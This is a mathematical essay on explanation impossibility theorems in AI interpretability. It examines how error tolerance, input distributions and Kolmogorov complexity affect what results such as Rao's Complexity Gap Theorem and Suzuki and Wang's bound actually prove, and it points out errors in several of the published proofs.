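# How error tolerance and the choice of inputs change what explanation impossibility results prove

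## What an explanation impossibility result claims

An explanation impossibility result is a theorem about the limits of describing one computation with a simpler one. The computation to be explained is a model f, such as a neural network with billions of learned parameters. The explanation g is a description of f that a person could follow, such as a rule, a small decision tree or a short program. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with the model. The theorems prove that, for certain models, no explanation simple enough to read is faithful enough to meet a stated standard.

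People draw practical conclusions from these theorems. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, conclude from theirs that AI governance should start from the premise that explanations are always incomplete. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, suggests that some regulatory proposals implicitly demand the mathematically impossible. Whether these conclusions follow depends heavily on how much disagreement between f and g the definitions allow and which inputs they count it on.

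### Budget, error and tolerance

Rao states the problem in its most general form, where the model and the explanation g are both functions from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y. An explanation budget k limits how complex g may be. Rao measures complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g (its Kolmogorov complexity). The set of all explanations within the budget is I<sub>k</sub>. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, instead use decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Their budget is the depth of the tree, which is the largest number of questions on any path to an answer.

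A budget is only a rough measure of what a human can understand, since a short program may still be baffling. This matters little for an impossibility proof. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation must be short to be readable, so a proof that rules out every short explanation also rules out every readable one.

Next comes the error. Let d(f(x), g(x)) be the distance between the two outputs on an input x. The worst-case error is the largest such distance on any input:

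$$E_\infty(f,g)=\sup_{x\in X} d(f(x),g(x))$$

The average error is the expected distance when inputs come from a probability distribution D:

$$E_D(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,d(f(x),g(x))\,]$$

If the outputs are labels, it is natural to set d to 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. The average error is then the probability of disagreement, which is the measure Bressan and colleagues use:

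$$E_D(f,g)=\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,f(x)\neq g(x)\,]$$

With this d the worst-case error can take only two values, and a single mismatch anywhere in X pushes it to 1.

Now the general form of the theorems. For some model f, no explanation within budget k has error at most ε:

$$\text{for every } g\in I_k:\quad E(f,g)>\varepsilon$$

Here E is the error the author has chosen and ε is the tolerance. The standard is exact faithfulness on every possible input if E is the worst-case error and ε is zero, and approximate faithfulness on D if E is the average error and ε is positive. A standard can also mix the two. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the largest disagreement over a limited region of inputs, built from one sentence and the variants made by substituting synonyms.

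The two errors are related in one direction only. An average of distances cannot exceed the largest of them, so (writing the expectation as a sum)

$$E_D(f,g)=\sum_x D(x)\,d(f(x),g(x))\;\le\;E_\infty(f,g)\sum_x D(x)=E_\infty(f,g)$$

In the other direction, a small average error guarantees only that d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ E<sub>D</sub>(f,g)/D(x) on any input x. If x almost never comes up, D(x) is tiny and the bound is too loose to be useful. If every simple explanation has a large average error, each also has a large worst-case error. But when a proof shows only that every simple explanation has a large worst-case error, one of them could still be right nearly all the time.

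Rao also describes the trade-off as a curve by defining the least error achievable with budget k and the least budget that achieves a given error. The first never increases as the budget grows, and the second never increases as the tolerated error grows.

### A function with a single exception

As a toy example of these definitions, suppose the inputs are all 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. The model f outputs 1 on one particular string s and 0 on all the others. The proposed explanation is "always 0".

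The explanation's worst-case error is 1, the maximum, because it is wrong on s. If all strings are equally likely, its average error is 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million. If s instead turns up 1% of the time and the other strings share the remaining 99% equally, the same explanation of the same model has an average error of 1%.

A small impossibility theorem also holds when explanations are decision trees in which each question asks for the value of one bit. No tree of depth 19 or less agrees with f everywhere. The path s takes through such a tree tests at most 19 of the 20 bits, and flipping an untested bit gives a different string that reaches the same leaf and gets the same output. But f outputs 1 on s and 0 on the other string, so the tree is wrong on one of them. A tree of depth 20 can test every bit, so the minimum depth for exact agreement is 20.

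| How error is counted | Error of "always 0" | Tolerance ε | Least tree depth that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | anything below 1 | 20 |
| Average, all strings equally likely | about 0.00000095 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Average, s drawn 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.005 | 8 |
| Average, s drawn 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the third row, where the tolerance is 0.5%, "always 0" fails, but a tree can test eight of the bits and output 1 when all eight match s. This tree is wrong only on the 4,095 other strings that share those eight bits, which together have a probability of about 0.39%. Testing only seven bits would raise the error to 0.77%, which is above the tolerance. So the same f needs 20 questions, 8 or none, depending on the error tolerance and the choice of inputs.

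### Post-hoc and causal explanations

The explanations so far are judged by comparing their outputs with the model's. They are post-hoc, meaning that someone fits a simpler account to a finished model's behaviour without claiming anything about its internal workings. Examples include small decision trees that imitate a neural network and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) classes LIME as behavioural.

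A causal explanation makes a further commitment, because it predicts what will happen if someone reaches into the model and changes its internal values. For current language models that means reaching into a transformer. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of blocks. In Ladner and Althoff's summary, each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list separately. Both add their result to a running total, the residual stream. If H is the stream before a block, the block computes

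$$H' = H+\mathrm{Attn}(H),\qquad H_{\text{new}} = H'+\mathrm{MLP}(H')$$

and after the last block a final layer converts the stream into a prediction of the next token. All these intermediate numbers, the activations, are open to inspection and to change. *Causal Abstraction* contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or manipulate the small parts with perfect precision.

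*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention as fixing some activations at chosen values and letting the rest of the network run as usual. The values often come from a run on a different input, in which case the intervention is called an interchange intervention.

Two networks that compute the 20-bit function f can share a post-hoc explanation but need different causal explanations. Suppose network A checks the first ten bits and the last ten bits against s separately, and outputs 1 if both match. Network B counts the mismatches over all 20 bits and outputs 1 if the count is zero. Both compute f without error, so the rule "1 on s, otherwise 0" is a perfect post-hoc explanation of either. "Two checks, then combine them" is a causal explanation, and it is true only of A, because B has no separate checks. It predicts that if somebody sets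 A's first check to "match" and feeds in a string whose last ten bits match s but whose first ten don't, A will output 1.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps must closely match the model's activations on data from a distribution D. Explanatory faithfulness therefore also depends on the choice of D.

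A separate question is which claims an experiment can support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If activations at a certain layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations causes refusal, the researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither finding shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the mechanism would hold up against a new jailbreak. A causal account can also be correct but incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris, which may be one of several mechanisms that jointly produce the behaviour.

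Causal explanations still fit the general form if we treat each "input" as a pair, made up of an ordinary input and an intervention, and count disagreements over pairs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) similarly treats faithfulness as relative to a chosen error measure and dataset, with ordinary data used to test whether the explanation and model agree observationally, and interventional data used to test whether the explanation is causally faithful.

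### Non-existence, hardness and vacuity

Authors use the language of impossibility for three rather different findings. It helps to look at the set of explanations that pass:

$$P(\varepsilon)=\{\,g\in I_k : E(f,g)\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

A non-existence result is a proof that P(ε) is empty. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem is one such result, with the tolerance set to zero. It proves that any explanation whose shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed constant must differ from the model on at least one input. Suzuki and Wang also prove a non-existence result, showing that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment has no explanation that is both short and completely faithful. They leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

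In a hardness result, P(ε) has members, but no efficient procedure finds one. Bressan and colleagues study when a small, accurate tree exists and leave aside how much computation it would take to find one.

A vacuity result shows that so many explanations pass, including ones that contradict each other, that passing tells us little. This is close to the opposite of non-existence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found this by brute force. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They then ran every circuit in it (every sub-network that connects inputs to output) on its own, and 85 reproduced the network's outputs with zero error. These 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings of their neurons as logic gates, more than 45,000 in total.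 When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result. If the function linking the network to the algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, then under five assumptions, any algorithm can count as an abstraction of any network that solves the task.

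Now raise the tolerance. An explanation with error at most 1% also has error at most 5%, so P(0.01) is contained in P(0.05), and in general P(ε) can only grow or stay the same as ε rises. (For decision trees, the set of all trees within ε goes by the name ε-Rashomon set, and it grows in the same way.)

This weakens non-existence results. An empty P(0) does not imply that P(0.01) is empty. In the 20-bit example, with all strings equally likely, a tolerance of one in a million was enough to admit a tree with no questions. Ruling out approximate explanations requires proving the theorem again at the larger ε, which may not be possible.

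A looser tolerance makes vacuity results stronger. The 85 perfect circuits still pass, and others may pass too. In the 20-bit example, if the budget admits every function on 20 bits, as depth 20 does, only f itself passes at tolerance zero. At a tolerance of one in a million, with all strings equally likely, a function may differ from f on one string, so 1,048,577 functions pass. They include "always 0" and every function that has a second special string besides s. Relaxing the tolerance to escape a non-existence theorem therefore leaves less reason to believe any one candidate, because more of them pass.

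Hardness does not follow this rule, because a larger ε can make the search easier or harder. It makes more answers acceptable, but it also adds cases in which an acceptable answer exists, and a search procedure must handle those too. Sometimes tolerance makes the search trivial. Someone who knows that f outputs 0 on every input except s, but doesn't know s, may need about a million runs of f to find it. If ε is one in a million, "always 0" is acceptable, and they can give that answer without running f.

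Allowing errors can also make an explanation harder to find. Suppose the explanation must be a parity rule, which outputs 1 when an odd number of chosen input bits are 1, and we have a list of inputs with the model's outputs. If some parity rule fits the whole list, Gaussian elimination (a standard method for solving linear equations) finds it quickly. But if the best rule fits only 90% of the list, finding a rule that does as well is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works and few computer scientists expect one.

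## Exact agreement on every input

Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem requires explanations to be exactly faithful. Rao uses it to support a bound on explanation error and a claim about regulation. All three results measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. A function g has Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the size in bits of the smallest program p that gives g's output on every input:

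$$K(g)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p,x)=g(x)\ \text{for all } x\in X\,\}$$

A short program can compute a rule such as "output 1 if the string has an even number of 1s", however long the strings are. But if a coin toss decides the output for each of the 2<sup>20</sup> strings of 20 bits, the shortest program will almost certainly be about a million bits long, because it has to contain the results of the tosses.

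An upper limit on K is easy to find. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) gives the standard argument for strings. The program "print" followed by a string produces that string, so the string's complexity can't be much greater than its length. For a neural network, the corresponding program is the file of weights plus the code that runs it. Suzuki and Wang count this file as a completely faithful explanation that nobody can read. A small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits when each parameter is stored in 8 bits. They estimate that a person reading non-stop gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the file once would take about 14 years.

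Lower limits on K(f) are much harder to establish than upper limits. The length of any program for f is an upper limit, but no general method can rule out a shorter program. Rao acknowledges that K is uncomputable. So we know that K(f) for the 7-billion-parameter model is at most about 56 billion bits, but it could be far less.

Switching U from one universal computer to another changes K by at most a constant, the same for every function, because a program written for one runs on the other if we add an interpreter of fixed length.

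### The Complexity Gap Theorem

The theorem (2.17 in Rao's numbering, though some readers cite it as 2.13) is that for some constant c,

$$K(g)<K(f)-c\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(x)\neq g(x)\ \text{for at least one } x\in X$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose g is more than c bits shorter than f but agrees with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g, which has length K(g), also computes f, so K(f) is at most K(g). This contradicts the assumption that K(g) is smaller.

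This is very nearly true by definition. K depends only on what a function outputs, and two functions that agree everywhere are the same function, so they have the same K. The theorem is the same fact in reverse: if K differs, the functions differ. Any other property of functions would do as well. If the largest output of f is 7 and the largest output of g is 5, they must disagree on some input too. The proof doesn't use the fact that f is an AI system or that g is meant to explain it. (It doesn't really use c either, as long as the same computer measures both complexities.)

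The theorem does not determine where the disagreement lies, how large it is or how often it occurs. Two functions can differ greatly in complexity and still agree on almost every input. Suppose the earlier function with a single exception takes strings of 1,000 bits, and outputs 1 on one randomly chosen string and 0 on all the others. Its shortest program is typically about 1,000 bits long, since anyone with the program could recover the string by trying every input. A program that always outputs 0 needs only a few bits, and it is wrong on one input in 2<sup>1000</sup>. Functions with nearly the same complexity can also disagree on every input, as a yes/no function and its exact opposite do, since adding an instruction to flip the answer turns a program for one into a program for the other.

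*The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay in a newsletter on AI assurance, describes the theorem's intuition as "the simpler the explanation, the larger the potential region of disagreement". The theorem doesn't establish this, though it may well be a common pattern. More importantly, the essay adds that the theorem does not guarantee any disagreement on the inputs that matter. Rao does prove, by a separate argument, that for functions chosen at random, every much simpler explanation is wrong on a large share of inputs.

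### A lower bound on the error

Rao's next result, Theorem 2.18, is an attempt to say how large the error must be. Write ε<sub>f</sub>(k) for the smallest error that any explanation within budget k can achieve. The theorem is that if k < K(f) − c, then

$$\varepsilon_f(k)\;\ge\;\min_{x\in X,\;y\neq f(x)} d(f(x),y)$$

The right-hand side is the smallest distance between any output of the model and any different output. The proof uses the Complexity Gap Theorem, which implies that g differs from f on some input x. Since f(x) and g(x) are different, the distance between them is at least the right-hand side. The worst-case error is at least as large as the error on x, so it is also at least the right-hand side.

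That last step works only for the worst-case error. Rao states the theorem for an unspecified error measure, but it is false for average error. In the 1,000-bit example, "always 0" has an average error of one in 2<sup>1000</sup> if all strings are equally likely, but the right-hand side is 1.

Even for the worst case, the bound depends almost entirely on what kind of output the model has.

| Output of the model | Distance between outputs | Lower bound on worst-case error |
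|---|---|---|
| A yes/no label | 0 if they match, 1 if not | 1 |
| A score from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001 | Absolute difference | 0.001 |
| Any real number | Absolute difference | 0 |

With labels, the bound is as large as possible, but only because this distance assigns the maximum error to every mismatch. With real numbers, other values can be arbitrarily close to f(x), so the minimum distance is zero (strictly, a limit rather than a minimum) and the theorem reduces to the claim that an error can't be negative. The same classifier can fall under either case. For example, a classifier might approve loan applicants when it puts their probability of repayment above 50%. If it gives an applicant 51% and the explanation gives 49%, the error is 0.02 when measured on probabilities and 1 when measured on decisions.

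Neither k nor K(f) appears on the right-hand side, so the bound is the same whether an explanation falls just short of the required length or is a billion bits too short. Rao calls this result the Error-Complexity Trade-off, but a trade-off would need the error to rise as the explanation gets shorter.

### The regulatory trilemma

Under Theorem 4.6, the result with the most direct bearing on policy, no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible explanation error. Rao concludes that regulators must restrict capability, tolerate error or give up explanations people can understand.

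In the proof, k<sub>human</sub> is the complexity of the most complex explanation a person can follow, and δ is the level below which errors are negligible. If capabilities are unrestricted, K(f) can be arbitrarily large, so it can exceed k<sub>human</sub> + c. Theorem 2.18 then gives a lower bound on the error. The proof ends with the claim that this bound exceeds δ for sufficiently complex models.

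Theorem 2.18 doesn't supply that final step. For yes/no labels, the bound is 1 as soon as K(f) exceeds k<sub>human</sub> + c, so the conclusion holds only in the sense that the explanation gets at least one input wrong. For real-valued outputs, the bound is zero however complex the model is.

A model can become more complex while a simple explanation of it becomes more accurate. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal pieces and toss a coin for each. If the coin lands heads, f has a small triangular bump on that piece, rising and falling with slope 1. Otherwise f is zero there. A program for f has to record all N tosses, so K(f) is typically about N bits. But each bump is only 1/(2N) high, so the explanation "always 0" has a worst-case error of at most 1/(2N). With a million pieces, f typically takes about a million bits to describe exactly, while "always 0" takes only a few bits and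 is never wrong by more than 0.0000005.

Two other passages in Rao's paper point the same way. Theorem 3.2 covers functions whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, where an input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. Its proof cuts the input space into a grid of small cubes and uses one constant output per cube, which gives an explanation with worst-case error δ and a length of at most about

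$$\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^{d}\log\frac{L}{\delta}$$

This bound doesn't depend on K(f), so for fixed L, d and δ, K(f) can grow without limit while the length needed stays capped. A large K(f) therefore can't by itself push the error above δ. But an explanation within the cap may still be too long to read. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the grid has 64 cells when d is 2 and about a trillion when d is 10.

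The other passage is in the proof of Theorem 3.18, where Rao argues that the minimum distance in Theorem 2.18 shrinks as models get more complex, because they draw finer distinctions. It shrinks in proportion to C(f)<sup>−γ</sup>, where C(f) is a practical measure of the model's complexity and γ is positive. The trilemma requires the opposite. A few lines later, Rao drops the minus sign, so the bound grows with complexity instead.

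A weaker version of the trilemma can also be proved by counting. There are fewer than 2<sup>k+1</sup> explanations of complexity at most k, because there are fewer than that many programs of length at most k. If the inputs are strings of k + 1 bits, each explanation can therefore be assigned its own input. Let f output 0 or 1 on that input, whichever is further from the explanation's output. Every explanation within the budget is then off by at least 1/2 on some input, so some models have no readable explanation that is close on every input. But this f is constructed only to contradict a list of explanations, and the argument gives no reason to think that a useful model resembles it.

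K(f) is also a poor measure of capability. A long table of coin tosses has very high complexity but is useless. Perfect chess play has low complexity, because a short program can achieve it by searching every possible continuation. That program would never finish in practice, but K ignores running time.

This affects how far the theorem supports criticism of existing rules. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Rao suggests that for complex models this may conflict with the demand for accuracy, and *The Explainability Trilemma* likewise argues that the Act doesn't make the trade-off explicit. But Article 13 doesn't require a short description that matches the system on every input. A regulation that did would conflict with the Complexity Gap Theorem. If a rule allows some error, critics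 would have to show that the allowed error is too small for the systems the rule covers.

### A stronger theorem about exact explanations

Suzuki and Wang's theorem also requires exact faithfulness, but it isn't true by definition, because it ties the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives output y on input x. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. For inputs and correct outputs drawn from the environment, and leaving out a constant and some logarithmic terms, they prove that

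$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y|X)]+\mathbb{E}[\text{length of explanation}]\;\gtrsim\;\mathbb{E}[C(Y|X)]$$

The first term measures the model's performance, and is lower when the model gives higher probability to correct outputs. The inequality holds because a predictor can be used for compression. Someone with an exact explanation of the model can compute its probabilities and so encode the correct output in about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program for y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. So if the environment is complex and the model performs well, the explanation has to be long.

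Applied to one answer at a time, the inequality can't show that an explanation must be much longer than the answer. The "print" argument applies here too, so C(y|x) can't be much greater than the length of y. For a yes/no output, it is at most a small constant. A 500-word answer is about 16,000 bits, at 4.6 characters per word and 7 bits per character, and most people can read it in about two minutes.

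The same compression argument becomes much stronger over many inputs if a single explanation has to cover them all. Suppose a model answers a million yes/no questions correctly and with near certainty, and the answers follow no pattern. An exact explanation must then be about a million bits long, because anyone could reconstruct all the answers from it. This is a reason to expect exact explanations of models that store many facts to be long, since the explanations have to include those facts.

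### Why anyone would want exactness

An exact standard doesn't require choosing an input distribution. *The Explainability Trilemma* describes a simple explanation of a retinal scan classifier that could match the model on every realistic scan and fail only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. The essay notes that such an explanation may become misleading if the clinic sees a new patient population or changes its sensors, or if an adversary looks for inputs where the explanation and the model disagree. An explanation that is right on every input stays right in these cases, so nobody has to monitor the inputs for drift.

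Claims that a model never does something also depend on every input. Suppose a hospital wants to know that a dosing model never recommends more than 50 mg, and it has a simple explanation whose recommendations never exceed 50 mg. Agreement on every input would guarantee that the model never exceeds 50 mg either, but if the two agree on all but one patient in a million, the model could still recommend an overdose for that patient.

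The same guarantee doesn't require exact agreement, though. If the explanation never goes above 45 mg and its worst-case error is 5 mg, the model never goes above 50 mg. The error bound does have to hold on every input.

Proving that a model never recommends a dose above 50 mg doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. If the last line of its code replaces any dose above 50 mg with 50 mg, reading that line is enough, even if nobody understands the billions of parameters in the network before it. The Complexity Gap Theorem rules out a short description of everything the model does, but not short statements about the model that are true on every input.

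## Allowing a share of errors

Most people would accept an explanation that is right on 99% of inputs. Allowing 1% of errors shrinks the shortest explanation to almost nothing for some functions but barely shortens it for others. For a yes/no function chosen at random, a counting argument gives the required length almost exactly. This length falls as the tolerance rises, but for functions with a few dozen input bits it is still far too long to read.

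### Random yes/no functions

A yes/no function on n bits has N = 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs, so a table of N zeros and ones describes it completely. The explanation g has a table too. If all inputs are equally likely, the average error of g is the share of entries where the two tables differ.

Take a single explanation and count the functions it explains to within a tolerance ε. These are the functions whose tables differ from g's in at most εN places. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, give the approximate size of this set, which goes by the name of a Hamming ball:

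$$V\approx 2^{N H(\varepsilon)},\qquad H(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

H is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 at ε = 0 to 1 at ε = 1/2. The true size is never larger than this estimate, and is smaller by at most a factor of roughly √N.

A budget of k bits allows fewer than 2<sup>k+1</sup> explanations. Together they explain fewer than 2<sup>k+1</sup> · 2<sup>NH(ε)</sup> of the 2<sup>N</sup> functions. To explain even half of all functions, the budget must therefore satisfy

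$$k\;\ge\;(1-H(\varepsilon))\,N-2$$

Below that level, each one-bit cut in the maximum explanation length halves the upper limit on the share of functions that can be explained. With n = 10 and a tolerance of 10%, (1 − H(ε))N is 544 bits, and fewer than one function in a thousand has an explanation of 532 bits or less.

A budget only slightly above this bound is enough for every function. Suppose we pick explanation tables at random. Each pick has probability V/2<sup>N</sup> of falling within the tolerance of a given function, so after N · 2<sup>N</sup>/V picks, the probability that they all miss that function is at most e<sup>−N</sup>. Since there are 2<sup>N</sup> functions, the expected number missed by every pick is below one, so some list of this length has an explanation within tolerance of every function. Such a list is called a covering code. A short program can find the first covering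 code by trying every possible list in order, then use a given position to look up the right explanation. The position takes (1 − H(ε))N bits plus a small multiple of n. The search would be extremely slow, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove both bounds in a more general form. The bounds belong to rate-distortion theory, which Shannon founded to study how far data can be compressed when some loss is acceptable.

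For n = 10, leaving out corrections of a few bits, the lengths are:

| Tolerance ε | Wrong entries allowed | H(ε) | Shortest explanation, (1 − H(ε)) · 1,024 bits | Length if we record part of the table and guess the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.081 | 941 | 1,004 |
| 10% | 102 | 0.469 | 544 | 819 |
| 25% | 256 | 0.811 | 193 | 512 |

The last column shows the obvious way to use the tolerance. To be wrong on a quarter of the entries, we can record half of the table and answer 0 for the rest, where 0 is right about half the time. We need fewer bits, about 341, if we group the entries in threes and record only the majority value of each group. Of the eight possible groups of three, two have no errors and six have one, so on average a quarter of the entries are wrong. Covering codes do the same with much longer groups and reduce the total to 193 bits.

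This non-existence result therefore still holds when some errors are allowed, though the explanation can be shorter. Allowing 25% error makes it 5.3 times shorter than exact agreement requires, but each extra input bit doubles the length, so three more input bits more than cancel the saving. For a random function on 40 bits, even an explanation that is right only 51% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss, needs about 317 million bits. Reading it non-stop would take a month at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume.

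### Rao's theorem on random functions

Rao also proves (Theorem 2.21) that for a random yes/no function on n bits, with probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>, every explanation has an error of at least 1/4. This holds for all budgets up to 2<sup>n</sup> − n, less a constant, which is almost the length of the function's whole table.

This can't be right for large budgets. An explanation can record the first three quarters of the function's table and, for every input in the remaining quarter, give whichever answer is more common there. This takes 0.75 · 2<sup>n</sup> bits plus a constant, which is well within Rao's range for large n, and it is wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs, whatever the function.

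The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count of coin tosses is likely to stray from its average. It shows that any one explanation matches a random function on at least three quarters of inputs with probability at most

$$e^{-2^n/8}=2^{-0.18\cdot 2^n}$$

Rao then applies the union bound, which means adding up this probability over all the explanations within the budget:

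$$2^{k+1}\cdot 2^{-0.18\cdot 2^n}$$

This upper limit on the probability is small only if k is below about 0.18 · 2<sup>n</sup>. Rao sets k to nearly 2<sup>n</sup> and claims that the second factor outweighs the first, but the exponents add up to about +0.82 · 2<sup>n</sup>. For n = 10, the limit is about 2<sup>830</sup>, which is above 1 and so rules nothing out.

The same proof does work for budgets up to 0.18 · 2<sup>n</sup> − n − 1. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the size of the Hamming ball raises the 0.18 to 0.189. No proof can raise it further, because covering codes give every function an explanation of that length with error 1/4. The true threshold is therefore about a fifth of the one Rao states. Above it, the achievable error keeps falling, to about 11% with a budget of half the table and about 1.3% with 90% of the table.

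Rao's broader conclusion is that every much simpler explanation of a random function has a substantial error. This is still correct if "much simpler" means less than a fifth of the length.

### Smooth functions

A random yes/no function can change its answer whenever a single bit changes. Many models are smoother, giving similar outputs for nearby inputs. For functions with Lipschitz constant L, whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance, Rao's grid of small cubes gave an upper limit on the length of an explanation, and counting gives a lower limit.

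The standard tool is ε-entropy, which *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* (2018) credits to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov. It is based on the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within ε of one of them. The ε-entropy is the base-2 logarithm of that number, or roughly the number of bits needed to name a good enough approximation. A covering code applies the same idea to tables of zeros and ones.

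Smooth functions can need long explanations. The space of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, divides into 5<sup>d</sup> cubes with sides of 0.2. A function can have a cone of height 0.1 and slope 1 at the centre of each cube, pointing either up or down. The directions can be chosen in 2<sup>5<sup>d</sup></sup> ways, and each choice gives a function with L = 1. Any two of these functions differ by 0.2 at the centre of some cube, so no single explanation can have a worst-case error below 0.1 for both. Most of them therefore need an explanation of about 5<sup>d</sup> bits, which is 25 bits for two inputs and 9.8 million for ten.

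In general this gives about (L/2ε)<sup>d</sup> bits. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) uses a similar arrangement of "hat" functions to show that the ε-entropy grows at least as fast as ε<sup>−d</sup> when L = 1. Rao's grid gives an upper limit of the same form except for an extra logarithm. The logarithm disappears if the explanation records only the change from each cube to the next, since neighbouring cubes have similar values. So for a fixed number of inputs, the explanation length needed for the hardest functions grows like (L/ε)<sup>d</sup>.

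Tolerance affects the length much more here than it does for random yes/no functions. Doubling the tolerance divides the length by about 2<sup>d</sup>, which is about a thousand for ten inputs. For a random yes/no function on 10 bits, doubling the tolerance from 1% to 2% reduces the length by only 7%, from 941 bits to 879.

Rao also gives a lower limit in Theorem 3.4, which states that any explanation of at most k bits has a worst-case error of at least about L · 2<sup>−k/d</sup>. Solving for k gives a required length of about d · log<sub>2</sub>(L/ε), which grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, not exponentially as Rao concludes. For ten inputs, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 33 bits, compared with 9.8 million from the cones. Rao also states the theorem for every Lipschitz function, but a constant function is a counterexample. It satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any L, and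 a very short program computes it exactly. The proof assumes that f varies as much as L permits, but L is only an upper limit on how much f varies.

The cone functions are hard to explain only if we require a small worst-case error. With ten input variables, they need 9.8 million bits under that requirement. But the cones fill only 0.25% of the input space, and most of each cone is close to zero, so if all inputs are equally likely, the explanation "always 0" has an average error of about 0.00002.

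Something similar holds for all Lipschitz functions when the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) uses the fact that for L = 1, a polynomial of degree about 1/ε approximates any such function with an average squared error of at most ε. The degree doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d, so for a fixed tolerance the number of coefficients grows as a power of d instead of exponentially. But a polynomial of degree 4 with 100 inputs still has about 4.6 million coefficients, which is too many to read.

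### Why a trained network may be easier to explain

All of these lower limits hold for most functions in a very large class, but they may not hold for a trained network, which is one particular function and is not picked at random.

The 7-billion-parameter model from the previous section is too small to be as complex as a typical function of 36 bits, which is less than five characters of text. The model takes up 56 billion bits, and the table of a random function on 36 bits takes up 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion. The model also can't reproduce an arbitrary arrangement of cones once there are 16 or more inputs, because 5<sup>16</sup> is about 153 billion.

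Some functions are still hard to explain when errors are allowed. For example, an exact explanation of the earlier model that answers a million patternless yes/no questions needs about a million bits. An explanation that may get 10% of the questions wrong still needs about 531,000 bits, and one that may get 25% wrong needs about 189,000. The counting bound applies in full to whatever part of a network's behaviour consists of memorised, unrelated facts.

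But networks also generalise, and no method can predict a random function on new inputs. A network that does well on new inputs must therefore be doing a task with some regularity. If the task has a short rule, that rule is an approximate explanation of the network. For example, suppose a network judges whether the king is in check in a chess position, and it is right on 95% of new positions. The ordinary definition of check then explains the network with an average error of 5% on positions of that kind. This argument doesn't apply to tasks without a known short rule, such as recognising sarcasm.

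As the tolerance rises, the required length also falls much faster for some functions than for others. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the curve of length against tolerance can take almost any shape, as long as it never falls faster than the size of the Hamming ball allows. One of their examples takes about 73% of N bits to describe exactly, but only 8% if a sixth of the entries may be wrong, whereas a random function would still need 35%. Allowing a third of the entries to be wrong makes the example's description almost no shorter.

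They also added random noise to a picture of a cross and used a compression program as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits, most of which encoded the noise. At about 250 bits, the best approximation to the noisy picture differed from the clean cross in only three pixels.

*Maximal Kolmogorov Complexity in a Hamming Ball* (2026) studies how complex a table can become after a limited number of changes. Changing 1% of the entries in an all-zero table with N entries can produce a table that takes about 8% of N bits to describe exactly. For a function on 40 bits, that is about 89 billion bits, yet "always 0" is right on 99% of inputs. A network that follows a simple rule with scattered exceptions would behave similarly, so its exact complexity would be a very poor guide to how hard it is to explain approximately.

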